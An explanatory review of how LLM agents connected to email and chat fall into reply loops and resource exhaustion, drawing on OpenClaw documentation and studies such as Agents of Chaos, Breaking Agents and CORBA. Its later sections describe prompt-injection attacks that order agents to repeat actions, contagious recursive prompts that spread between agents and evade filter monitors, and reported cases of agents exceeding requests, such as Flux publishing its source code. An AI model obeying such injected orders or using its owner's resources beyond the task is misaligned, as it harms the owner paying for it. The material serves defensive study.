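# Loops and resource exhaustion in LLM agents connected to email and chat

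## How an agent connected to email or chat works, and what it can run out of

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses actions, uses tools to carry them out and reads the results. Some agents have messaging access, so they can send and receive email or chat messages. The owner controls the agent and pays for it, but any non-owner who knows its address or shares a channel with it can also write to it. Unless a filter drops the message first, the agent uses the owner's resources to read it. Outsiders can therefore draw an agent into an endless exchange, leave processes running on its machine, run up the owner's bill or stop the agent from answering anyone.

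Much of the evidence on these failures comes from OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running a personal AI assistant on one's own devices. It connects a language model the owner chooses to messaging services, files, tools and a scheduler. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty researchers two weeks to try to break six OpenClaw agents. Those agents ran on versions from February 2026, but the defaults quoted below come from OpenClaw's documentation from autumn 2026 unless another date is given.

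### From an incoming message to a reply

OpenClaw's central component is the Gateway, a single long-lived process. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds the connections to every chat service the agent uses, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord and Signal. For a Gmail account, Google's notification service calls a small watcher program, which forwards the mail to the Gateway. For other email providers, OpenClaw offers a plugin that watches the mailbox directly.

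Suppose a stranger writes to ask whether the owner is free on Thursday. The Gateway matches the message to a session, which is the stored record of one conversation, and starts a run, which is all the work that follows from one trigger. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, runs in the same session proceed one at a time. This keeps two runs from editing the same record at once, but it also means a slow run can delay whatever comes next in that session.

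The program then assembles the context, the text that the model receives, which contains far more than the stranger's question. It opens with general instructions, a list of tools and a set of files from the agent's workspace that cover its personality, operating rules, user profile and long-term memory. By default, the program cuts each file off at 20,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000, according to OpenClaw's *Token use and costs*. A token, the unit in which models read text and providers charge for it, is roughly four characters, so the files come to at most about 15,000 tokens. The conversation so far follows, including earlier tool calls and their results. The program normally leaves out daily memory logs unless the agent looks them up.

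The model reads all this and returns a request to look at the calendar. The program runs the calendar tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A step is one model call plus the tool call it leads to. On the second call, the model returns text instead of a tool request, and the Gateway sends the text to the stranger. The question, tool result and reply all go into the session's history, which will be part of the context for the stranger's next message.

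A run has no fixed number of steps. It continues for as long as the model keeps requesting tools, and OpenClaw by default allows 48 hours for each attempt with a given model. A direct request also requires a visible answer by default. If the model returns the agreed marker for "no reply", the program treats it as an empty result, and the sender must still get an answer.

### Runs that no message starts

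OpenClaw agents wake on a timer as well as in response to messages, so they can keep acting after people stop writing. The timed run, called the heartbeat, happens every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. The Gateway starts the run in the agent's main session with a standing instruction to follow a short checklist and report anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the model returns a fixed phrase and the Gateway sends no message. In the version that Shapira and colleagues used, the agent could edit the checklist, which was an ordinary file, and so could in principle write itself a to-do list and work through it over successive heartbeats.

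A silent heartbeat still requires a full run. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens with the full history and 96,000 to 240,000 with fresh sessions. If heartbeats include the main session's history, anyone who lengthens it makes every later heartbeat use more tokens, even if they never write again.

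Cron jobs, named after the Unix scheduler, run at set times, such as a briefing at seven every morning or a calendar check in twenty minutes. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* describes the earlier design, in which a job either queued an event for the main session to handle at the next heartbeat or ran in its own session. The schedule is stored in the Gateway, not in the model, and OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that it survives a restart. Restarting a misbehaving agent therefore does not remove a job that someone has talked it into creating. An isolated job has a default limit of 60 minutes per run, but this does not limit how many times the job runs.

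OpenClaw has since renamed cron jobs "automations", and its *Heartbeat migration* explains how heartbeats became ordinary automations. First setup creates a "Proactive check" that still runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies another interval.

### What runs out

Money is the most obvious resource. Owners who pay by the token are charged for each run. For owners who have a subscription with a usage quota, an agent that runs too much stops working until the quota renews. Owners who run the model on their own hardware pay for the electricity and have to wait while the model runs.

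Time is scarce because runs in a session queue behind one another. OpenClaw detects stalled work and can abort it after at least five minutes without progress, but it does not count a run as stalled while the run keeps making progress, even if that progress is pointless.

The context cannot exceed the model's context window. When a conversation approaches that limit, the program has to drop or summarize something, and the model no longer sees the removed text at the next step. OpenClaw's *Compaction* notes that summarizing changes only what the model sees, while the full history stays on disk. Log files, attachments and the output of background processes also accumulate on disk, and the mailbox has its own quota.

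The last resource is permission to send messages, which is easy to overlook because the email provider or chat platform controls it rather than the owner. Providers and platforms limit how much an account may send, and they may suspend accounts whose activity looks like spam. An agent that sends too much can lose the ability to send at all, and if it shares the owner's account, the owner loses it too.

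### Why long threads grow expensive

A language model does not itself retain a conversation between calls. Either the agent program resends the history or the provider stores it and feeds it back in. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that earlier tool results can be billed again as input either way. They derive the cost for an agent whose tools return results of constant size. The same arithmetic applies to messages.

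Let the first context have P tokens, and let each exchange add T. The first call processes P tokens, the second P + T, the third P + 2T, and call number n processes P + (n − 1)T. Over N calls the total input is

N·P + T·N(N − 1)/2.

The first term grows in proportion to the length of the thread. The second grows with its square.

Suppose P = 10,000, which is plausible given the workspace files above, and T = 500, about the length of a message and a reply of a few paragraphs. After 100 calls the agent has processed 3.475 million tokens, of which 1 million are fixed material and 2.475 million are repeated history, although the thread itself contains only about 50,000 tokens of conversation. The fixed material makes up at least half the total up to the 41st call, and the history makes up more than half after that. A thread of 200 calls needs 11.95 million tokens, almost three and a half times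 as many for twice the length. Because N counts model calls, a reply that needs three tool calls first increases N by four.

The 100-call thread uses 3.475 million input tokens in total, which cost $17.38 at an assumed list price of $5 per million. Output tokens cost extra, usually at a higher rate, but each is billed as output only once.

Caching lowers this bill. The provider keeps the processed beginning of a prompt for a limited time and charges less when the next call begins the same way. In the example, 59,500 tokens are new and the other 3.4 million are repeats. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the thread would cost about $2, excluding any surcharge for storing the text. Doubling the thread's length would still more than triple the cost, because caching doesn't reduce the number of repeated tokens. Caches also expire. OpenClaw gives an example with a one-hour cache,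 which would expire before each reply from a correspondent who answered every two hours. Anthropic charges more for writing to the cache than for ordinary input, so such a thread could cost more with caching than without it. OpenClaw has an optional setting that trims the history once the cache has expired.

Compressing the history can stop the total number of input tokens from growing quadratically. OpenClaw summarizes older messages automatically, and once the context stops growing, the total rises only in proportion to the number of calls. But by default this happens when the session nears the limit of the context window, which can be very large. For Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw assumes a window of one million tokens. The example thread would reach that size after about 1,980 exchanges, by which time the agent would have processed about a billion input tokens, costing about $5,000 at the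 assumed price without caching. With the 272,000-token budget that OpenClaw sets by default for some recent OpenAI models, compression would start after about 524 exchanges and 74 million tokens. A large window is convenient in normal use, but it lets someone who keeps the agent busy run up a larger bill before compression starts.

Deleting the history would be cheaper still, but it breaks tasks that depend on earlier results. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with full, compressed and no history, using models from two providers. Keeping the full history raised the mean cost of a session by 21.2 to 35.9 percent, even with cached input counted at its lower price. On twelve tasks that needed earlier results, agents with compressed history succeeded ten times with one provider and eleven with the other, while agents with no history succeeded twice with each. The gap is wide, but twelve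 tasks is a small sample.

### Loops, denial of service and denial of wallet

A loop is a repetition that nothing ends. In a reply loop, each automatic answer triggers the next, as in a nine-day exchange between two of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. A loop can also occur without an attacker or a second party. While setting up their agents, Shapira and colleagues told one to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered because the instruction didn't say when to stop. After several rounds of correction, they restricted it to unread mail. An agent with this fault can remain available to its owner, and a few duplicate replies use few resources.

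Denial of service means making a system unavailable to its intended users. Someone can do this by filling the agent's mailbox with large attachments. The agent doesn't have to repeat anything, and the bill stays small because mail that the mailbox rejects never reaches the model.

Denial of wallet means causing a system to run up charges that its owner must pay. Zhang and colleagues trace the formal definition to work by Kelly and colleagues on serverless computing, where customers pay for each use, so an attacker can spend a customer's money by using the service. For example, a non-owner might ask an agent every morning for a long, carefully researched report on some harmless subject. Each run finishes and the agent keeps answering everyone else, but the owner pays for work they have no use for.

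One failure often leads to another. A reply loop keeps adding to the owner's bill unless the owner has capped spending. With a cap, an attacker can use up the authorized amount and interrupt the owner's task, as Zhang and colleagues observe of their own attacks. A cap therefore limits the financial loss but makes an outage easier to cause.

### The design of *Agents of Chaos*

In their February 2026 experiment, Shapira and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine in the cloud, with 20 gigabytes of storage, running around the clock. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model with openly available weights, and shared a server on the chat platform Discord. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. The agents had ProtonMail accounts and answered routine email on their own. They could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator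 rights, and rewrite any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions.

The researchers first told the agents to find the addresses of named people in the laboratory and send them greetings. They then opened the agents to anyone in the laboratory and to interested collaborators, who were to look for weaknesses however they liked. Twenty AI researchers took part. The study presents eleven cases from this period in which agents failed, along with several unsuccessful attempts to make them fail.

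One instance is enough for the method to show that a failure is possible, but the method can't show how often it happens. Shapira and colleagues say explicitly that they did not set out to estimate rates. The design also doesn't allow a fair comparison of the two models, because they ran on different servers, had different owners and were provoked in different ways.

People started most of the agents' actions. Heartbeats and cron jobs were unreliable for part of the study, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Shapira and colleagues report in a later version that an upgrade on 10 February fixed the execution errors in cron jobs, but the agents still rarely created such jobs unless their owners told them to. The experiment therefore probably understates failures that depend on an agent waking itself up.

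But the tests probably overstate what a stranger can do. The later version of the paper acknowledges that the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which an agent is not meant to serve several users and untrusted people should have no direct access to channels such as Discord. An owner who followed them would shut out many of the people who tested these agents. Email is harder to close off because anyone with the address can write. For untrusted mail, OpenClaw now describes a separate reader agent with restricted powers.

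## Reply loops between agents

Two agents can keep replying to each other after both have finished their task. *MARG* (2024) describes a group of language-model agents that jointly review scientific papers. A leader agent sends messages to the others, and the program returns every response to the leader. The leader sometimes thanked the group, often when the task was already complete. The others then told the leader it was welcome, and it thanked them for their responses. Nobody had attacked the system, and each message was a normal reply to the one before it.

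An exchange between agents is a reply loop if every message prompts a reply, the agents cannot choose to stay silent, and nothing counts the exchanges. In MARG, the program ran each worker's model on every message from the leader and always treated the output as a reply, so a worker had to answer even a thank-you.

### Taking away one condition at a time

A reply loop needs all three conditions, so removing any one of them is enough to end it. Each removal has its own weakness.

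An agent doesn't have to answer every message. In a chat channel, its program can ignore messages that don't mention the agent by name, so a general thank-you wouldn't start a run. For email, standards let programs label automatic replies so that other programs don't answer them. But the chat rule wouldn't stop two agents that begin every reply with each other's name, and the email rule works only if the sender's program adds the label.

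A participant can also be allowed to leave a message unanswered. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help people find places and routes, includes simulated users who can end the conversation. If the agent's reply is only a fact or a courtesy and contains no question, the simulated user treats the conversation as over. It may also leave after two consecutive turns without new information. These rules would have soon ended the exchange of pleasantries in MARG. However, the simulated user also leaves if the agent writes only that it is still planning, so the conversation can end before an agent that needs more time has finished.

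The program has to let an agent stay silent, because new messages keep reaching the agent even after it says it will stop. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent, Ash, that announced more than a dozen times during an argument on Discord that it was done responding. It still answered each new person who addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, and that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed without a mute function. OpenClaw lets agents respond silently to heartbeats, but by default this option does not extend to direct requests.

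A fixed turn limit ends a conversation regardless of what the messages contain. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of language models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, or 10 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to run longer on their budget. The limit kept the debates from running indefinitely, but a limit like this cuts off useful conversations as well as pointless ones.

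### How long an exchange lasts

A small model, offered here as an illustration and not drawn from any study, shows how the willingness to answer affects the length of an exchange. Suppose that two agents write to each other and that each answers any message with probability p, regardless of what came before. After the opening message, a second message follows with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The average number of messages is

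1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

If each message has probability p of getting a reply, an exchange averages 2 messages when p = 0.5, 10 when p = 0.9, and 100 when p = 0.99. If both agents always answer, it never ends. A small increase in p adds far more messages when p is already high. Going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.04 messages on average, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 50.

Because every call includes the thread so far, token use grows faster than the number of messages. On average, the two models together read 1/(1 − p)² messages, counting repeats. Suppose, as in the earlier single-agent example, that each message has 250 tokens and each call also includes 10,000 tokens of fixed material. An exchange with p = 0.9 then takes 125,000 input tokens on average. One with p = 0.99 has ten times as many messages on average but takes 3.5 million input tokens, which is 28 times as many.

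In a group channel, several agents may answer the same message. If there are m other agents and each answers with probability p, a message draws m·p replies on average. When m·p is below 1, the traffic dies out after an average of 1/(1 − m·p) messages in total. When it is above 1, the traffic tends to grow. In a group of five agents with p = 0.3, each round has on average 1.2 times as many messages as the one before. One opening message leads to an average of about 38 messages in round 20 and about 225 in total by then. Removing one agent lowers the factor to 0.9, and an exchange averages 10 messages. With only two agents, the average is below 1.5 messages.

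Even when exchanges grow on average, many can die out by themselves. In the group of five, if the agents decide independently, about 60 percent of exchanges die out and the other 40 percent keep growing. An owner who tested the channel three times would have about a one in five chance of seeing nothing alarming.

Real agents are more likely to answer a message that ends in a question than one that ends in thanks, and agents built on the same LLM will often react to the same messages. A program may also collect several messages and answer them in one run, which slows the growth in traffic. The fixed-probability model therefore can't predict the traffic in a particular channel, but it does explain why adding one more agent to a quiet channel can change how the whole group behaves.

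### A false alarm and a supposed twin

Shapira and colleagues began testing looping after an accident. Some of their agents were answering each other, apparently without end, and the owner panicked and took down one of them, Flux. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages and getting the agents to write more. In the model above, p was below 1, but the person kept supplying new opening messages. Heavy traffic alone therefore doesn't establish that agents are in a loop. An owner can check by keeping people out of the channel for a while, since a true loop will go on without them.

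The researchers then tried four times to create a loop, each time through a non-owner's request over Discord. The first two requests gave Ash files to monitor, and the other two brought Ash and Flux together.

In the third attempt, the non-owner asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on their recent projects. Both agents joined in, but Flux saw its own earlier messages in the channel, labeled with its user ID, and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash identified the mistake but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

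An agent that mistakes its own messages for someone else's can loop without a partner, because each reply it posts becomes a new message to answer. A program can prevent this by discarding messages that carry the agent's own ID. In this case, nothing outside the model was set to stop the exchange, so the six minutes observed in this single instance don't establish an upper limit on how long such a loop can last. The source code becoming public was a more serious consequence than the tokens used.

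### The mutual relay

For the fourth attempt, the non-owner told both agents to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation started with a question about how agents coordinate. The instruction required a reply to every message, the follow-up questions always gave the agents something to answer, and nobody set a number of exchanges.

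The two versions of the study give different accounts of how long the exchange lasted and how it was stopped. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues wrote that it had so far lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and that the owner intervened after more than a week. In the later version, they write that it lasted about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents themselves stopped the cron jobs they were using for the relay. They no longer give a token count.

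The later account is probably more reliable, since it gives a date and links to logs of the channel and of Ash's session. It also weakens the result considerably, because in it the agents stopped without help, whereas in the February account they continued until a person stopped them. Even in the later account, nothing outside the model guaranteed that they would stop.

### What the relay cost

If the figures are accurate, the agents used 60,000 tokens over nine days, or about 6,700 a day. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, the whole relay would have cost 30 cents, or about 3 cents a day. If the agents used all 60,000 tokens in a single hour, the rate was 216 times as high. A relay that kept up that rate would use 1.44 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $7.

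The 60,000 tokens are probably a count of the text the agents wrote, not everything the models read. With 10,000 tokens of fixed material per call, 60,000 would be enough for only six calls, in which two agents could hardly hold a long conversation and design a protocol.

If the 60,000 tokens count only the text of the messages, and each message has 250 tokens, the relay consisted of 240 messages. To answer them, the two models would have read about 9.6 million tokens, made up of 2.4 million tokens of fixed material and 7.2 million tokens of repeated history. At the same price and without caching, that would cost about $48, or a little over $5 a day if the relay lasted nine days. The cost could have been from well under a dollar to around $50, depending on what the 60,000 tokens include.

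Even the cheapest version of the loop shows that a non-owner with access to two agents can, with a single request, set them working at their owner's expense with no agreed end. It doesn't show that such a loop is financially dangerous. The cost depends on how many messages the agents exchange and how long their contexts are, so the loop's duration alone is a poor measure of it. A relay with fast replies could cost more in an afternoon than a slow one does in a week.

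The relay is also weak evidence of how often agents fall into loops by themselves, because both agents had explicit instructions to keep answering. To repeat the attack on agents with different owners, a stranger would have to persuade each agent separately, or at least get one to bring the other into the exchange.

### Was it a loop or work?

Through the relay, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and created a skill, a reusable set of instructions, based on it. Flux also left behind a scheduled job that checked for new messages from Ash. Two agents working on a joint project are arguably not in a loop at all.

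By the February account's definition, the agents were in a loop because they had to answer every message and no limit applied. That definition concerns what keeps an exchange going, regardless of whether the messages are any good. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) similarly defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. A path that produces a useful document can still fit that definition.

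Not every open-ended collaboration is a loop by this standard. People who discuss a project by email don't agree on a maximum number of messages, but they can leave a message unanswered, and they usually do once they have something better to do. For agents, a time limit is enough to prevent a loop. If the program had enforced a limit of one hour, Ash and Flux could have written the same protocol in the same messages without being in a loop.

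A definition based on usefulness would be harder to apply. Someone would have to judge the exchange while it was going on, and it isn't obvious whose purposes should count. The non-owner had asked for a conversation, and the agents added the protocol themselves. The owner might find the result valuable and still object to paying for another week of the exchange. Shapira and colleagues take the exchange as a sign that agents may use resources for unintended tasks even when nobody is attacking them.

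The later account makes the case less clear. If the agents could stop the relay themselves after an hour, the instruction still allowed them to stay silent, and the relay was a long exchange that happened to end. But an owner watching the channel while it was running could not have known whether it would end.

### Overnight conversations in Project Vend

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. For the second phase, they added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel created for the two agents. Nobody had told them to keep a conversation going.

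Employees sometimes woke up to find that the agents had chatted all night and had moved on from business to "eternal transcendence". In one exchange that Anthropic published, Cash declared an "ultimate final achievement" and Claudius replied with what it called the ultimate final response and conclusion. An agent that answers every message will also answer a farewell, so saying goodbye does not end the exchange.

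Both agents mention a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes, but the figure appears in their own celebration of the shop's results, alongside an "infinite pipeline" of business, so it isn't a reliable measure of how long they chatted. Anthropic doesn't report the number of messages or tokens, so the resources used by these overnight chats remain unknown. The account does show that requiring one agent to report to another can be enough to start a long exchange, even without a hostile request.

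Anthropic eventually solved the problem with more aggressive prompting. In the model above, better instructions lower p, and conversations become short if p falls far enough. But instructions do not cap the length of a conversation, so an agent that usually follows them can still occasionally chat all night.

### What long conversations turn into

Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic compares their overnight conversations to a pattern it had already seen between copies of Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary of that finding, in more than 90 percent of conversations the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and very few words. This may happen because each copy answers the other in a slightly more positive tone, so a small bias builds up over many turns.

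Ko and Geiping's own debates suggest that the pattern is not limited to one model, although the content differs. They compared seven models on 20 topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its conversations on different topics ended up more like each other than like those of any other model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself. The models also settled into distinct patterns when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones, and repeated runs of selected debates ended similarly.

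A model's behaviour also depends on its partner. Across 17 pairs of different models, the two models' final messages were on average 23.6 percent closer together when they debated each other than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash ended 52.7 percent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart. Some models moved further toward their partners than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would with its own copy and 1 means it ends where its partner would with its own copy, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 increased their partners' use of flattery the most.

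An owner who tests an agent only against a copy of itself may therefore misjudge how it will behave with a stranger's agent. Mutual praise is also a likely way for a conversation to continue after its subject has run out. But the experiment required an answer at every turn, so it can't show whether any of these models would have stopped if allowed to. To estimate p, researchers would have to give the models a way to stay silent and count how often they used it. The debates also ended after 20 turns, far fewer than two agents could exchange overnight on Slack.

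### Exchanges that get stuck on a task

Agents can also get caught in reply loops while staying on task. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes sales and negotiation agents whose counterpart will proceed only if they click a link or sign a confidentiality agreement. Their rules forbid this, so they politely decline, and the negotiation stalls while the context keeps growing. The agents are right to refuse, but the counterpart can respond to each refusal by repeating the demand. By contrast, a simulated user in MapSatisfyBench who is asked to click a link refuses and immediately ends the conversation.

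Agents on the same side can also block one another. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research that found circular exchanges and runaway token use across seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports a related failure called local deadlock, in which agents depend on each other in a circle and the overall task makes no progress. Deadlocked agents use few resources if they wait silently, but they can enter a reply loop if they keep asking each other for what they need.

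Multi-agent systems were significantly more prone to local deadlock on two benchmarks, Terminal Bench 2.1 and NL2Repo Bench, where each part of a task depends heavily on earlier parts. On two others with fewer such dependencies, single agents more often stopped before they had finished or checked the work. Making agents stop replying sooner would help with the circular exchanges but could also make these early stops more common.

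## Messages that order an agent to repeat itself, and how they spread

A reply loop needs at least two participants, or one agent that mistakes its own messages for someone else's. But a single message can also make an agent repeat itself if the message orders it to and the model obeys. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a message, file or tool result as if it were an instruction from its owner. The owner's request, the agent's operating rules and a stranger's email all reach the model as text in one context, and the model can't reliably tell who wrote which part.

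Suppose an owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one email contains a single sentence ordering the agent to repeat its last action many times. Each time the model obeys, it requests the tool again, which keeps the run going. If each repetition adds as much text as an exchange in the earlier 100-call thread, 100 repetitions would also cost about $17.

A message that orders an agent to repeat itself can pass a filter built to catch theft or damage, because it need not involve a payment, a password, a deletion or anything else forbidden. The owner allows each individual action, and the harm comes from the number of them, which a filter doesn't count if it examines one message or tool call at a time. Owners can't simply ban repetition, because plenty of ordinary work requires it, such as sending a reminder to everyone on a list.

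### The *Breaking Agents* experiments

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) ordered agents to repeat themselves in 144 tasks in an emulator, where a language model simulated more than 300 tools. They added the order to the end of the owner's request and counted the failed tasks. The failure rate rose from 15.3 to 59.4 percent with GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1 to 32.1 percent with GPT-4, and from 10.5 to 88.1 percent with Claude-2.

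Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that more advanced models resist the attack better. The results for the two GPT models fit this conclusion, but Claude-2 failed less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo without the attack and far more often with it. A model that follows instructions well may also be more likely to follow injected ones.

The agents had to understand the order for it to work. When the researchers instead reworded the request or swapped letters for lookalike characters, the failure rate barely changed. Adding machine-generated nonsense had little effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo, though it raised Claude-2's failure rate to 20 percent. The number of toolkits an agent had made no clear difference, but some toolkits seemed to matter. The attack succeeded on all five agents with tools from Twilio, a service for text messages and phone calls, but five agents are too few to show that messaging tools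 are the reason.

The "infinite loop" in these experiments ended when the agent reached its maximum number of steps. Zhang, Tan and colleagues counted failed tasks, relying on each agent's own judgment of whether it had finished. For the peer-reviewed version (2025), they checked these judgments by hand and found false-positive rates of about 1.3 percent without an attack and 2.1 percent in a sample of attacked cases. The failure counts therefore look sound, but they can't be used to calculate what the attacks would cost, because the experiments didn't measure tokens or money.

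### What an outside sender can do

In the emulator, the order was part of the owner's request, which a stranger normally can't change. Zhang, Tan and colleagues also built two working agents, one that handled Gmail and one that analyzed data in CSV files. They tried placing the order in the owner's request, in the email or file the agent read, and in the agent's memory. They also tested orders to take a specific wrong action.

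| Where the order was | Gmail agent: loop | Gmail agent: wrong action | CSV agent: loop | CSV agent: wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | 90% | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Email or file | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's often-cited failure rates "exceeding 80%" depend largely on orders in the owner's request, so they apply more to an owner who pastes a stranger's text into a request than to a stranger who sends an email. When the order to loop arrives by email, the relevant figure is 20 percent. That figure is imprecise because the Gmail test used just 20 email templates. If each counted as one case, four successful attacks would be compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 42 percent.

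Emails that ordered a wrong action succeeded much more often than emails that ordered the agent to repeat itself. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that an agent may ignore an instruction to repeat its earlier actions, while a direct request to send a message more easily triggers a tool. The 20 percent is therefore not an upper limit on how often a hostile email could disrupt this agent. If every incoming message triggered the same outgoing email, the agent would send spam without ever entering a long run.

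The loop also had no lasting effect. After a successful attack, the researchers kept the exchange in the agent's conversation history and gave the agent ten ordinary instructions. It carried out all ten normally, which suggests that an old order in the history is much less dangerous than a new one.

### Asking the model to check the message

Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested a simple defense in which the agent's model first checked whether an instruction was harmful or against policy. The model flagged none of the orders to loop, though it flagged all the attempts to steal data and 84 to 90 percent of the attempts to cause direct harm, depending on whether it was given the full request or only the injected part.

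They then changed the question to ask whether the instruction was meant to cause a malfunction. The model flagged 20 percent of the loop orders when it saw the full request, but still none when it saw the order alone. Detection of data theft fell to between 69 and 78 percent, and detection of direct harm to between 40 and 43 percent. An owner who replaced the first question with the second would lose a good deal of protection against theft and gain a little against loops. Asking both questions would avoid that trade-off but would require another model call for every message.

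### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude-2 are long out of date, and nobody appears to have published a success rate for emails that order a current model to repeat itself. The closest published rates are for attacks that use web pages. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested an attack on a team of agents that could hand tasks to one another. One web page asked a shopping agent for its role and got it to bring in a research agent. Another page told the research agent to hand a task back to the shopping agent, whose original request was still unanswered. The framework couldn't resolve this circular dependency and crashed.

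This happened in all 12 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10 of 12 with GPT-5.2 and 7 of 12 with GPT-5.4. It never happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually warned of a suspicious request and stopped before the second page. Added safety instructions reduced the rate for Sonnet 4.5 to 8 percent, but only to 67 percent for GPT-5.2 and 42 percent for GPT-5.4. A planning step before each task didn't help.

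These results show that some much newer models still follow outsiders' instructions that put them in a loop, and that closely related models can behave very differently. They don't measure how often this happens over email. The attack also ended in a crash, so it could keep the owner from getting an answer but couldn't run up charges indefinitely.

Text can also prolong a run by persuading an agent to continue rather than ordering it to. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text that led agents to treat their tasks as unfinished. Across eight models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks tailored to each model made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average as they did without the attacks, and 25 times as many in the worst case. The tools were simulated, and the average increase was far short of an endless run. But such text may be harder to filter than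 an explicit order to repeat, since it can look like advice to be thorough.

### From one agent to the next

An agent that obeys an injected order may pass it on in its own messages. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker control of one agent that communicated with others. Between Gmail agents, the order to loop succeeded in 30 percent of cases and the order to take a wrong action in 50 percent. When a CSV agent sent its results to a Gmail agent, the rates were 80 percent for the order to loop and 75 percent for the wrong action.

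The CSV agent ignored every order hidden in its files but could still pass one to a more susceptible agent. The Gmail agent may have trusted the results because handling them was its assigned task. The 30 percent figure applies better to a stranger using their own agent, because the 80 percent figure assumes the attacker controls an agent that already supplies the target with work. Both figures cover only the step from the attacker's agent to its target, so they don't show that the target would infect a third agent.

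### CORBA

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, designed an order that spreads indefinitely. They represent a group of agents as a graph whose links show which agents can pass messages to each other. Let P be the malicious prompt, R the response it produces, and a(P, t) the response of agent a to P at time t. The agent is blocked from time t₀ if

a(P, t) = R for all t ≥ t₀.

The attack is recursive because R contains the same order as P and goes back to the agent that wrote it, which then produces R again. It is contagious because R also goes to the agent's neighbors. If every agent obeys, every agent reachable by messages from the starting point is blocked after a finite number of steps.

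The formula describes only what an agent does with P, so an agent could satisfy it and still answer other messages normally. The agent becomes unavailable only if the repeated prompt takes up its time or crowds out other work, which could happen if messages wait in a single queue.

Recursion matters most when the order has to pass through many agents. Suppose each agent obeys with probability 0.5 each time it receives the order, independently of earlier attempts. If each agent passes the order on only once, it has about a 3 percent chance of getting through five agents in a row. If each agent instead keeps resending the order until the next one obeys, the next agent has only about a 3 percent chance of refusing five times in a row. Real refusals are less independent, because a model that rejects a message once is likely to reject it again.

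Discarding an agent's own messages would keep it from responding to itself, and would have prevented Flux's confusion about its supposed twin. But two neighboring agents could still send the order back and forth.

Zhou and colleagues tested groups of three, five and ten agents in AutoGen and CAMEL, two open-source frameworks for multi-agent systems. The agents shared a chat history and ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo or Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran ten trials of each setup, with a randomly chosen agent receiving the order first. For comparison, they used the loop order from *Breaking Agents* with a request to spread it.

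CORBA blocked between 22 and 100 percent of the agents, depending on the setup. It blocked more than the older order in 14 of the 24 setups, the same share in two, and fewer in eight, including all six with GPT-3.5-Turbo. In groups of ten, CORBA blocked 61 percent of agents on average and the older order 47 percent. CORBA's effect peaked within two turns on average. The reported times are identical for all four models even though the share of agents blocked varied widely, so the times probably reflect the order in which agents spoke more than how susceptible each model was.

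CORBA's advantage was clearer when agents could write only to certain others. The researchers arranged them in chains, cycles, trees, stars and random networks, and CORBA did better than the older order in every case. In chains, it blocked 78 to 88 percent of agents, compared with 43 to 45 percent for the older order. In stars, where every message passes through a central agent, it blocked 92 to 98 percent, compared with 72 to 82 percent. In a separate test with six agents in free conversation, CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

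When GPT-4o monitored the agents' messages for danger, it intercepted less than a quarter of the attacks. Its instructions listed violence, pornography and unspecified safety hazards, so the result mainly shows that a general content filter is poorly suited to detecting these attacks. Looking for unusual wording didn't help either, because CORBA's text was about as predictable to a language model as ordinary conversation.

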